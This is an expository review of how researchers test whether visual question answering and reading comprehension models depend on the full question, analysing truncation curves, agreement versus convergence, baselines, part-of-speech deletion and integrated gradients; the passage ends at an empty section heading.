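# Testing whether neural models use the whole question: truncation, word deletion and answers that settle early

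## What it means to test whether a model uses the whole question

Question answering is a standard way to measure what a neural network can do with language. Researchers give a model a large set of questions, compare its answers with answers that people supplied, and report the percentage that match. Fewer researchers have tested how much of each question the model needs to produce its answer. They remove some of the words, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

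Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, give a typical case. They gave a model a photograph and longer and longer openings of the question "What type of surface is the man standing on?" The model answered "umbrellas" after "What", "shadow" after "What type" and "kite" after "What type of". Adding "surface" changed the answer to "grass", which is correct, and the remaining five words made no difference.

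On a benchmark, this answer counts as correct whether or not the model needed all nine words. Accuracy on full questions therefore does not show which words the answer depended on. This matters when the questions change. If the last five words had no influence, the model would also answer "grass" to "What type of surface is behind the man?", even if a brick wall were behind him. For 40% of questions, the same model gave the same answer to the first half as to the whole.

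### The tasks

Researchers have run such tests mainly on three kinds of task. One is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model receives an image and a question about it, such as "How many people are waiting in the queue?", and returns a short answer. The dataset behind the 2016 tests has about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images, with answers from ten people for each question. The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) explains that an answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it and partial marks if one or two did.

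In reading comprehension, questions are about a passage of text instead of an image. The answer is usually copied from the passage, and some datasets add questions whose right answer is "unanswerable". Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, worked with five reading comprehension datasets. In one example, they cut the question "Who was the Norse leader", whose answer is "Rollo", to "Who was", then to "Who", then to nothing.

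In open generation, the broadest task, a language model receives a text and writes a continuation, such as a sentence, the solution to a maths problem or a working program. Models can succeed here too when the question is cut off. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, reached 63.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark when given only the first 80% of each problem.

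### Selecting an answer and writing one

The three VQA models that Agrawal and colleagues studied are classifiers. Each turns the image and the question into lists of numbers, combines them, assigns a probability to every answer on a fixed list, and outputs the most probable one. By contrast, a model that generates text builds its answer piece by piece from a general vocabulary.

Cho, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation*, measured what the list costs. With 3,129 candidate answers, the best answer to 1,558 of their 26,280 test questions, about 6%, was not on it. On those questions their network scored 7.1 as a classifier and 13.1 when it wrote its answers. (The classifier scored above zero because the marking scheme gives partial credit for less common human answers.)

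A classifier has to return an answer from its list even when the question is just the word "What", and an ordinary VQA list has no entry for "this question is incomplete". Its answer to a fragment therefore doesn't show that the fragment was enough. A language model can output a request for the missing words, so it is more informative when it answers the fragment instead.

Written answers are harder to compare than a classifier's outputs, which are either the same entry or different entries. "Grass" and "He is standing on grass" are different strings with the same content. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* that GPT-4o scored 32% on a standard VQA dataset under the official string-matching rules, and 88% after humans corrected the marking. A study of question fragments that relied on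 such rules would count many changes of wording as changes of answer. Using a second language model as the judge helps, but the scores can depend on the version used. On another dataset, two versions of GPT-4o gave the same answers scores that differed by 6%. The problem is growing because, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), the field is moving towards models that give free-form answers.

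Most language models sample their words at random by default, so two runs on the same complete question can give different answers. The fair baseline for a shortened question is therefore how often two runs on the complete question give the same answer, which will be somewhat below 100%.

### Notation and measures

A question is a sequence of words, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and c is the other input, which may be an image, a passage or answer options. The model's answer is f(x, c), and the correct answer is y. A partial question, or prefix, consists of the first k words, x₁ to xₖ. Any altered version of the question is x′, whether it is cut short at the end or missing words from the middle, and ∅ is the question with no words.

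The tester chooses what belongs to x and what belongs to c, and this choice can decide the result. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) deleted words step by step from the descriptions of 50 programming problems and ran the resulting code against the original tests. After the last step, the programs still passed in 85% of cases. (The paper puts the final loss at 90% of the prompt, but removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times, as its protocol describes, would leave about a third of them.) The prompt also contained starter code with a descriptive function name, which can give away the task on its own. This name was part of c, and when the experimenters replaced it with a neutral word, the median pass rate fell to 65%, which shows that c had contained much of the question.

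Three quantities recur in this literature. For a set of N questions:

- The **agreement rate** is the share of questions for which f(x′, c) = f(x, c). It compares the model with itself, and y does not enter into it.
- **Retained accuracy** is the accuracy of f(x′, c) divided by the accuracy of f(x, c), with y as the standard for both.
- The **empty-question baseline** is the accuracy of f(∅, c), the score of the same model when it receives only the image, passage or options.

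Agreement and accuracy can come apart, as five invented questions show. Here x′ is the first half of each question.

| Question | Correct answer y | Answer to full question | Answer to first half | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the boy holding in his hand? | kite | kite | kite | yes |
| How many chairs stand around the table? | 4 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Is the dog on the sofa asleep? | no | yes | yes | yes |
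| Where in the house is the lamp? | kitchen | bedroom | kitchen | no |
| What colour is the smaller car? | red | red | white | no |

The agreement rate is 3/5, or 60%, but only one of those three stable answers, the kite, is correct. Accuracy is 2/5 on both the full questions and the halves, so retained accuracy is 100%. Retained accuracy alone does not show that the second half of the questions changed two of the five answers, making the one about the lamp wrong and the one about the car right.

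The lamp example has a real counterpart in a model that Agrawal and colleagues tested. Given only the first three words of "Where is the light fixture in the photo?", the model correctly answered "bathroom", but given the whole question it answered "window", which scored zero.

The agreement rate limits how much accuracy can differ between x and x′. If each answer is either right or wrong, only questions whose answers changed can contribute to the difference, so it is at most 1 minus the agreement rate. With 95% agreement, for example, accuracy differs by at most five percentage points. Accuracy can stay the same, however, even when many answers change.

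Retained accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, the accuracy a model retains when the question is empty. The model in the grass example scored 54% on full questions and 24% from the image alone, so it retained 44% of its accuracy with no question at all. A result for half-questions is informative only to the extent that it exceeds 44%. The baseline can be high in current language models as well. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options.

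A model can score higher on the no-question baseline than when it sees part of the question. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading dataset with many unanswerable questions, Sen and Saffari measured an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 75.6 for full questions, 22.8 for the first word alone and 49.5 for no words. The score was higher with no words than with one mainly because the model did better on the unanswerable questions. A high score on empty questions can therefore come from the mix of correct answers in the dataset, even if the model found nothing in the passage.

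### Why a model can answer part of a question

These networks can compute an answer from an incomplete sentence. The grass model encodes the question with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each. The classifier can use that list to choose an answer after the fourth word or after the ninth.

Other designs are less obviously suited to this, because a bidirectional LSTM also processes the sentence from its end, and a Transformer such as BERT relates all the words to one another at once. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) showed that these models can still be run on prefixes, by supplying the first word, then the first two, and so on, and recomputing as needed. Madureira and Schlangen scored each intermediate output against the model's own final output, which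 separates instability from error. The agreement rate is based on the same idea. BERT did better than the other networks on complete sentences, but partial sentences hurt its results more.

A network can produce an output for a fragment even if its training did not prepare it for fragments. Developers trained most of the models in these tests only on complete questions. Sen and Saffari, for example, trained on the original questions and shortened only the test questions. For such a model, "Who" on its own is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data.

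Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters by imagining a network that learns to label single words as positive or negative and then receives a blank symbol in place of a word. The symbol never occurred in training, so the network cannot have learned from the data what to do with it. The network's output will depend largely on its design and its random initial weights. The same may be true when a model answers "umbrellas" to "What". This is less of a concern the more the fragment resembles a real question, and "What type of surface" is already close to one.

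One remedy is to include fragments in the training data. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (2018) describes a model for a quiz in which the question arrives one word at a time, so its developers cut each training question at a random point. Hase and colleagues added copies of their training texts with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Training on fragments makes a model's answers to them easier to interpret, but it also produces a different model. To learn how an existing system treats its questions, researchers still have to test it on inputs it was not trained for.

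Language models are a partial exception, because a model that learns to predict the next word has processed the opening of every text in its training data. But it learned to continue those openings, and the natural continuation of half a question is the rest of the question.

### Three claims

Suppose a model gives the same answer to x′ as to x on most of the questions in a dataset. A result of this kind might support any of three claims:

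1. The dataset does not require the missing words: it is possible to score well on these questions without them.
2. This model does not use the missing words: they have no influence on its answers even when they are present.
3. This model does not understand the question.

The claims concern a collection of questions, the workings of one network and an ability, and they need different evidence. The reasoning that language models write out before answering shows how much these claims can differ. In some of the cases that Balepur and colleagues examined, a model given only the answer options guessed what the missing question was and then answered the question it had guessed.

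## Cutting the question short and finding where the answer settles

A truncation test gives a model the first few words of a question, adds a few more at a time, and records the model's answer at each length. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh ran one on three visual question answering models in 2016 and concluded that such models often "jump to conclusions", meaning that they settle on an answer after only part of the question. The experiment's main figures are easy to misread.

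### The 2016 experiment

The procedure of Agrawal and colleagues had four steps:

1. They took models trained on the VQA training set and ran them on the separate validation set, giving each model the image and the full question and storing its answer.
2. They cut every question to a fixed percentage of its length, keeping the words on the left, and ran the model again with the same image.
3. They computed the agreement rate and the accuracy of the new answers.
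4. They repeated this for lengths from 0% to 100% and plotted two curves for each model, one for the agreement rate and one for accuracy.

At 100% the agreement rate is 100% by definition. At 0% the model has only the image.

CNN+LSTM, the model in the grass example, is the simplest of the three. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes its design in detail. The model encodes the image and the question separately, so the image doesn't affect how the LSTM encodes the words. It then multiplies the two resulting lists of numbers together and selects an answer from the 1,000 most frequent in the training data.

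The other two models use attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the input than to others. ATT, which weights both image regions and question words, led the public VQA leaderboard in early June 2016. MCB won the 2016 VQA Challenge on real photographs.

Most of these questions have between four and ten words, so 50 per cent of a question is usually two to five words. Rounding can also change the answer. Forty per cent of the nine-word question "What type of surface is the man standing on?" is 3.6 words, and CNN+LSTM answered "kite" after three words and "grass" after four.

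### How VQA answers are marked

If n of the ten people who answered a question gave the same answer as the model, the basic score is min(n/3, 1). Before comparing answers, the scoring program removes articles and punctuation, ignores capitalization and turns number words into digits.

To make machine scores comparable with human ones, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues refine the score by leaving out each of the ten people in turn, scoring the answer against the remaining nine, and averaging the ten results. If three people gave the model's answer, the score is 2/3 in the three groups that leave out one of them and 1 in the other seven, which averages to 0.9, or 90%. The possible scores are therefore 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% for zero, one, two and three matching people, and 100% for four or more.

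This explains some odd results among the examples that Agrawal and colleagues print. CNN+LSTM answered "2" to "How many different directions are the benches facing?" and scored 90, although the listed answer is 3, so three of the ten people must have said 2. It answered "yes" to "Is there a tram to the west of where the people are?" and scored 100, although the listed answer is "no". At least four people must have said "yes", and if "no" was the most common answer, "no" would also have earned full marks. On such a question the model could switch between the two answers as it receives more words, which would lower its agreement rate but leave its accuracy unchanged.

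### Results at half the question

Agrawal and colleagues highlight the midpoint of the curves. The last column below multiplies full accuracy by retained accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on full questions | Agreement at half | Retained accuracy at half | Accuracy at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 54% | 40% | 68% | about 37% |
| ATT | 57% | 49% | 74% | about 42% |
| MCB | 60% | 45% | 67% | about 40% |

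The more accurate models did not consistently settle on their answers earlier or later. MCB was the most accurate on full questions and kept the smallest share of that accuracy when given half the question, but its agreement rate was between those of the other two models. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

The agreement column also shows that CNN+LSTM changed its answer on 60% of questions between the halfway mark and the end. Those changes raised its accuracy by 17 points overall, or by about 29 points on average across the questions whose answers changed. The two curves don't show how many answers went from right to wrong. But even if all the unchanged answers were correct, they would supply only 40 of the model's 54 points, so at least 14 points came from answers that changed as the model read the later words.

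Part of the 68% that CNN+LSTM retained comes from the image alone, which gives 24% accuracy. Adding the full question raised accuracy to 54%, while adding only the first half raised it to about 37%. The first half therefore accounts for about 43% of the question's contribution (13 of 30 points), and the second half for the other 57%.

This fits poorly with one of the paper's conclusions. Agrawal and colleagues infer from the 40% agreement rate that the model relies more on the first few words than on the words towards the end. But at the midpoint, most answers had yet to change, and more than half of the question's contribution to accuracy was still to come. The test is also asymmetric, because it measures the effect of the second half only when the model already has the first. A fair comparison would also require running the model on the second half alone.

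The 43% figure depends on which score is used as the floor. The 24% floor comes from image-only runs, described in an appendix to the 2016 paper, that replaced the question with the average of all question vectors, an input that matches no real question. That score is low for this dataset. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues report 29.7% for answering "yes" to everything and 28.1% for a model trained on images alone. With a floor of 29.7%, the first half would account for only about 29% of the gain. These two baselines come from a different part of the dataset, so the comparison is approximate. The 24% floor is right for measuring how much the question adds to this particular model, while the "yes" floor is right for measuring how much the model improves on a constant answer.

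Another baseline from the 2015 paper comes even closer to the half-question result. It uses only a question's opening words, such as "what color" or "how many", and returns the most common answer to training questions that begin that way. It scored 37.5% without any image, roughly the same as CNN+LSTM, which scored about 37% with half the question and the photograph. The test sets again differ, and the same model design scored 57.8% on the set used for the baseline, a few points above its validation score.

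### Yes/no, number and other questions

The overall figures combine three kinds of question for which the results differ. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the analysis with CNN+LSTM and ATT separately for questions answered with "yes" or "no", questions answered with a number, and all others.

The models differed most on yes/no questions. ATT's answers settled after only the first few words, while CNN+LSTM needed at least 35% of the question. Once its answers settled, each model was already as accurate as on the full questions. On number questions and other questions, the two models followed similar curves.

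Agrawal, Lu and colleagues report scores for simple baselines, which help to interpret this. The last row is for the CNN+LSTM design with the full question and the image.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Most common answer for the opening words | 71.0% | 35.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained on the image alone | 64.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Image and full question | 80.5% | 36.8% | 43.1% |

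Yes/no questions make up about 38% of the dataset, and on these the full model beat a constant "yes" by less than ten points. A model that recognises a yes/no question from its first word can therefore reach most of its final accuracy on these questions by answering "yes". Its answers to the fragments can also often match its answers to the full questions. If it answered "yes" to every fragment and to 70% of the full questions, the agreement rate would be 70%, even though it had learned only the type of question from the fragments.

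On number questions, which make up about 12% of the dataset, the score was one point higher with the image and the full question than with the opening words alone. Keeping most of that accuracy when the question is cut short would be unremarkable, since the full question hardly helped the model.

A truncation test is most informative on the remaining half of the dataset. There, the opening words alone gave 9.4%, against 43.1% for the full model, which leaves a large gain to trace to the rest of the question or the image. A single figure such as 40% agreement averages these questions with the many yes/no questions, where a match is far easier.

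### Agreement is not convergence

Agrawal and colleagues write that for 40% of questions the model "seems to have converged" by halfway through the question. This wording conflates two quantities. In describing their method, they refer to the percentage of responses that "do not change when more and more words are fed", but their graph plots the percentage of partial questions that receive the same answer as the full question.

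Write aₖ for the model's answer to the first k words, so that aₙ is its answer to the full question. The model agrees with itself at length k if aₖ = aₙ. It has converged by length k if aₖ and every later answer equal aₙ:

aₖ = aₖ₊₁ = … = aₙ

The convergence point is the smallest k for which this holds. Finding it requires the answers at every later length, whereas checking agreement at k requires only two answers.

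If a question has converged by length k, its answer matches the full-question answer at k (aₖ = aₙ) and at every later length. The share of questions converged by k therefore cannot exceed the agreement rate at k or at any later length. A question can agree at k without having converged, because its answer may change afterwards and then return.

The 2016 result is thus an upper limit: by the halfway mark, at most 40% of questions had converged for CNN+LSTM, 49% for ATT and 45% for MCB. The agreement curve also gives a lower limit, but it is useful only near the end of the question. If three truncated lengths remain before the full question and the agreement rate at each is 95%, at most 15% of questions can disagree at any of them, so at least 85% have converged. With 40% agreement, the same calculation gives no information.

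The paper prints five complete traces for CNN+LSTM, which make it possible to find the convergence point exactly.

| Question | Successive answers | Convergence point | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many different directions are the benches facing? | yes, 2 | word 2 of 8 | 90 |
| Is there a tram to the west of where the people are? | outside, beach, yes | word 3 of 12 | 100 |
| What company is a sponsor of this match? | shadow, nike, polo | word 3 of 8 | 0 |
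| What type of surface is the man standing on? | umbrellas, shadow, kite, grass | word 4 of 9 | 100 |
| Where is the light fixture in the photo? | bathroom, outside, bathroom, counter, on left, window | word 6 of 8 | 0 |

For the grass question, agreement is 0 at the first three lengths and 1 at every later length, so the two quantities are equal here.

The answer to the light fixture question took much longer to settle. It settled on "window" only at the sixth word, after the model had given the correct answer, "bathroom", at one word and again at three. Those two earlier answers count toward the accuracy curve but not the agreement curve.

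In all five traces, the final answer never disappears once it has appeared, so agreement and convergence begin at the same word. They would begin at different words if the whole light fixture question were "Where is the". The model's answers after each word would be "bathroom", "outside" and "bathroom", so it would agree with its final answer after one word but converge only at the third. Since the model can drop an answer and later return to it, the true share of converged questions at the midpoint may be well below 40%. Five examples cannot show how often this happens, especially as the authors chose them to illustrate early convergence.

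An early convergence point also doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. The answer "polo" settled after "What company is", before the model had received the word "sponsor", but the correct answer was Continental Airlines. The answer "grass" settled almost as early and was right.

### What the authors meant by the phrase

In their 2016 paper, Agrawal and colleagues say that the models "jump to conclusions". They also call the models "myopic", because they tend to fail on questions unlike those in training, and "stubborn", because they often give the same answer to a question whatever the image. The researchers say they use these adjectives, and "listening" for the processing of words, only to make the findings easy to communicate, and do not claim that the models are human-like.

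Their second caveat is that the behaviour is in some sense "correct", given the design of the models and the data. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the answers in the training set, so a well-trained model will reproduce the statistics of that set. If most questions beginning "How many" have the answer 2, then "2" is a sensible response to "How many". Jumping to conclusions means ignoring information one should have waited for, and the model in this experiment had no way to wait.

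A model can reach its full-question answer early and still make full use of the later words, which may only confirm the answer or be redundant. The truncation curves alone therefore cannot show whether the model ignores those words, though Agrawal and colleagues also removed words from other positions, by part of speech.

### Measuring stability word by word

Researchers who build interactive systems have had separate names for these quantities since before the VQA experiment. A system that responds while a person is still speaking has to produce early output, and frequent corrections are a nuisance. Madureira and Schlangen used three such measures in 2020 to test language models on growing prefixes:

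- **Correction time** is how far into the input the model makes its final decision, from 0 (at once) to 1 (at the last word). It corresponds to the convergence point.
- **Relative correctness** is the share of intermediate outputs that match the final output. It is agreement, averaged over the lengths of one input.
- **Edit overhead** is the share of all edits that were unnecessary, which for a single label means every change after the first output.

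The traces of the two main VQA examples differ on all three measures. For the grass question, correction time is 3/8, relative correctness is 6/9 and edit overhead is 3/4. For the light fixture question, they are 5/7, 3/8 and 5/6.

The networks that Madureira and Schlangen tested were less stable when labelling a whole sentence than when labelling each word, as expected, since a sentence's label can depend on words the network has not yet received. Question answering is closer to the sentence task. The networks also changed their outputs more often when the final output was wrong. The window trace fits that pattern, but the polo trace does not. Madureira and Schlangen also tried to train a classifier to predict errors from instability, without success.

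They also trained networks on sentences cut at random points. These networks made fewer unnecessary changes to their output on prefixes, so some late convergence points in a truncation test may occur because the network wasn't trained on fragments. Networks trained this way were usually somewhat less accurate on complete input. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.5% for BERT and from 82.2% to 72.8% for an LSTM.

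A more recent measure replaces the answer itself with probabilities. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, wanted a speech model to start reasoning before the speaker had finished, which requires knowing when enough of the question has arrived. They took a worked solution and answer for each training question, and used a separate language model to estimate how probable these were after each word. Their "question completeness" after p of N words is

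ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ X_p) / D(X_N ‖ X_0)

Here X_p is the probabilities given the first p words, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The value is 0 with no question and 1 with the full question. The 43% calculated above for CNN+LSTM has the same form, with accuracy in place of divergence: 1 − (54 − 37)/(54 − 24) = 0.43. Both measures start from the result without a question, so a model gets no credit for what it can achieve without one.

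The measure distinguishes questions that a fixed cut would treat alike. "What is the capital of France is it New York or Paris?" is effectively complete after "France", with half the words still to come, whereas "What is the capital of France?" is incomplete until its last word. Shih and colleagues let reasoning begin at the first word where completeness reaches 0.95. They note that completeness can fall again when the next words leave the sentence grammatically unfinished. For the same reason, the first crossing, like a first match, is not a convergence point.

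After training on examples with early reasoning, the speech model was often unable to revise its reasoning when the rest of the question arrived, which is close to literally jumping to conclusions. The team then trained it further on pairs of responses, preferring those that reached the correct answer with shorter reasoning. This cut the delay before a response by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. An earlier answer can hold a model back in a live conversation, but it could not in the 2016 experiment because each prefix was a fresh run.

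### Recent vision-language models

A search found no study that repeated the truncation curve on a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest design is in *Composition, Not Conversation* by Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026). They wrote 300 questions about 93 images and had a language model divide each question into three to six pieces. In one condition, the tested model saw the whole image and received one piece per turn, replying each time. In another, the conversation ended with the complete question restated.

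| Model | Full question at once | One piece per turn | Pieces, then full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.8% | 14.2% | 43.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 46.3% | 19.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.9% | 53.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

The two smaller models lost more than half their accuracy when the question arrived in pieces, while the two stronger ones lost only a few points. Restating the question raised accuracy above the single-turn score for three of the four. If early replies had fixed the outcome, restating the question should have made little difference. The loss therefore seems to come more from failing to combine the pieces than from keeping an early answer, although Ministral-3-8B did not recover fully.

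These scores do not show where an answer settled, because Teja and colleagues marked only the last reply in each conversation. A correct answer that the model later abandoned earned no credit. The pieces also differ from the 2016 prefixes because the model's earlier replies remained in its input and a simulated user could rephrase a piece before passing it on. But the conversations contain a reply after every piece, so marking all of them would give a curve of agreement against the amount of question received, and a convergence point for each question.

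Other current tests vary the wording or the image and leave the question whole. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote four new versions of a question for each of 540 images and ran eleven models on them. They also withheld the image from six of the models. On the original questions, those six scored between 40% and 69% with the image and between 5% and 9% without it. By contrast, an LSTM that received only the questions scored 48.8% on the 2015 VQA dataset, although the questions and the marking were different. Withholding the image measures how well a model does with the question alone, the reverse of the 24% floor for CNN+LSTM. A model that relies heavily on the image could pass this test and still ignore the second half of every question.

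## Deleting words by kind, by importance or at random

A truncation test always removes the end of a question, so it cannot separate the effect of a word's position from that of its content. English questions tend to open with a question word and name the particular object or place later. If the answer stays the same without the second half, the network may respond weakly to late words, or those words may have added little. Word ablation can remove words from any position, but its results depend on how the tester picks them. Researchers have picked words by grammatical kind, by measured influence on the model, and at random.

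### Deleting one part of speech

In an ablation alongside their 2016 truncation test, Agrawal and colleagues dropped all words of one part of speech at a time from the questions and counted how often the answer stayed the same. Dropping wh-words, such as "what" and "where", changed most of the answers, and dropping pronouns changed the fewest.

People would struggle with different deletions than a classifier does. They could still easily answer the grass question without its wh-word ("type of surface is the man standing on?"), but not without its nouns ("What of is the standing on?"). The wh-word is quite useful to a classifier, however, because it helps narrow a list of a thousand answers to places, numbers or things.

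The ranking changes when the questions are split by type. On yes/no questions, CNN+LSTM and ATT were both most sensitive to adjectives, which makes sense for questions like "Is the cup empty?" On number questions, CNN+LSTM was most sensitive to adjectives and ATT to wh-words. On all other questions, both models were most sensitive to nouns.

Wh-words lead overall but come first in only one of these six cases, possibly because they occur mostly in questions whose answers change easily. To take invented numbers, suppose that dropping nouns changes 70% of answers to "other" questions and 20% of answers to yes/no questions, while dropping wh-words changes 65% of answers to "other" questions. Yes/no questions rarely contain a wh-word, so if the two types are equally common and only questions containing the deleted kind of word count, nouns average 45% and wh-words 65%.

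Wh-words nearly always come first in a question, so deleting them does not fully separate the effect of a word's kind from the effect of its position. A cleaner test would move the wh-word later in the question before deleting it, as in "The man is standing on what type of surface?"

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, dropped one word at a time from questions to a similar network and measured the change in the probability of its original answer. A wh-word was more likely than any other kind of word to be the most important in its question, followed by adjectives and nouns. This measure favours wh-words because a question usually has only one, while it may have several nouns, and only one of them can rank first. The number of times the answer changed also predicted whether the original answer was right, with 72% accuracy. Madureira and Schlangen later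 tried to predict errors from instability on prefixes, but failed.

### Keywords and verbs in reading comprehension

In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) studied which kinds of word a reading comprehension network needs. They took 800 SQuAD questions that the network had answered correctly and estimated each word's influence with LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. They then removed words one at a time, least influential first, and recorded the shortest version of each question that the network still answered correctly.

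When "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" was cut to "type", the network still answered "sedimentary". Across the dataset, 51% of the shortest versions included a wh-word. A single word was enough in 32% of cases, and in 18% that word was a noun. But 10% of the questions kept seven words or more, so the network did not reduce every question to one or two keywords.

Basaj and colleagues marked generously, counting an answer as right if it shared at least one word with the reference answer. For example, they accepted "impediments and difficulties so that other people may read it without hindrance" where the reference was "impediments and difficulties". Under this rule a shortened question can pass even if the network has become less certain where the answer ends, so some of the shortest versions are probably too short.

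The same team also changed words instead of deleting them, which keeps the question close to its normal length and form. In *Does it care what you asked?*, Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2018) replaced verbs with their antonyms, or with a random verb if they found no antonym, and negated auxiliary verbs. For example, "How many teams participate in the Notre Dame Bookstore Basketball tournament?" became "How many teams drop out in…". The network gave the same answer in 90.5% of cases, and its average confidence fell only from 0.61 to 0.60.

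Rychalska and colleagues conclude that the network learned to devalue verbs, citing its average attention scores of 5.43 for nouns and 2.32 for verbs. But auxiliary verbs such as "is" lower the verb average, and main verbs score 4.16. The network thus gave main verbs considerable weight, yet changing them rarely changed the answer. One reason is that often only one sentence in the passage contains the noun in the question, so the network can find the answer without the verb.

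### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Deleting a word removes information, but it also makes the sentence ungrammatical and moves every later word forward. A changed answer might result from any of these.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the effects by retraining. They deleted words by kind from a block of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text and measured how well a language model predicted the text that followed. In the main experiments, they trained a new model for each kind of deletion, so that the altered text was familiar to it. They scored the loss as

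(L_deleted − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

where L is the average prediction error with the altered block, with the full block and with no block. A score of 0 means that the deletion cost nothing, and 1 means that it cost as much as removing the whole block.

For the 256 tokens after the block, keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. Keeping only function words, such as "the" and "of", removed much more. When O'Connor and Andreas instead trained a model on normal text and deleted words only at test time, deletions that had done little harm after retraining did considerable harm. Much of that harm therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the text. They warn that question answering might give very different results, and a short question has less repetition to make up for deleted words than 512 tokens of an article.

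Deleting a word removes information and also makes the question's wording odd. If the model's answer changes, the odd wording alone may be the cause. This ambiguity doesn't arise when the answer stays the same despite both changes, so the small effect of dropping pronouns is easier to interpret than the large effect of dropping wh-words.

The shift in position that deletion causes matters too. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), deleting function words lowered language models' accuracy on a grammar test more than masking them in place did.

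Larger language models also lose accuracy when supposedly empty words disappear. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Words removed | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| Articles | 41.5% |
| Words and punctuation that GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3% |
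| All stopwords (common function words) | 36.5% |
| All stopwords and punctuation | 35.1% |

Without stopwords, the model kept 85% of its accuracy but only 64% of its margin over guessing (11.5 of 18 points). Guessing scores 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. Razzhigaev and colleagues argue that models use function words and punctuation to store context. In a separate experiment, they could reconstruct the preceding text more easily from a model's internal state at such words than at nouns. The deletion results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, that text with words deleted was rare in the models' training data.

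Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, reports a smaller effect for GPT-4o-mini. Removing stopwords shortened 1,242 prompts by 29.6% on average, and the new outputs scored 0.913 against the old ones on BERTScore, which measures similarity by comparing the meanings of words. Similarity is a looser form of agreement and does not show whether either output was correct. Chokshi kept all wh-words and negations, expecting their removal to change the meaning.

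### Measuring a word's influence with integrated gradients

A word's part of speech is only a rough guide to whether a particular network uses it. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues instead measured each word's influence on the network's answer and used the results to decide which words to delete, replace or add. They measured influence with a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

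The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly, can measure an input's influence, but it fails when the output has levelled off. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at an input of 2 is 0, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1.

Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from an uninformative reference input, b, moving in a straight line to the real input, x, and adding up the gradients on the way:

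IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the probability of the network's answer, xᵢ is one component of the input, and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real one. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and adding the values for those numbers gives the word's attribution. The attributions of all the words add up to F(x) − F(b). If the network gives "grass" a probability of 0.9 with the full question and 0.3 with the reference input, the attributions add up to 0.6, though some may be negative.

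For b, Mudrakarta and colleagues used the original image with an empty question made of padding symbols. The attributions therefore measure only what the question adds to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input for which the output is close to zero, but an image without a question can already make one answer likely. Mudrakarta and colleagues left out the cases in which the empty question gave the same top answer as the full one, so their list of influential words comes only from questions whose words changed the top answer.

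In their main example, a VQA network correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. The network still answered "very" when "symmetrical" was replaced with "spherical", and even when the question was "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address interactions between words. This is a limitation for questions, because "how many" indicates a numerical answer but neither word reliably does so alone.

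### The overstability test

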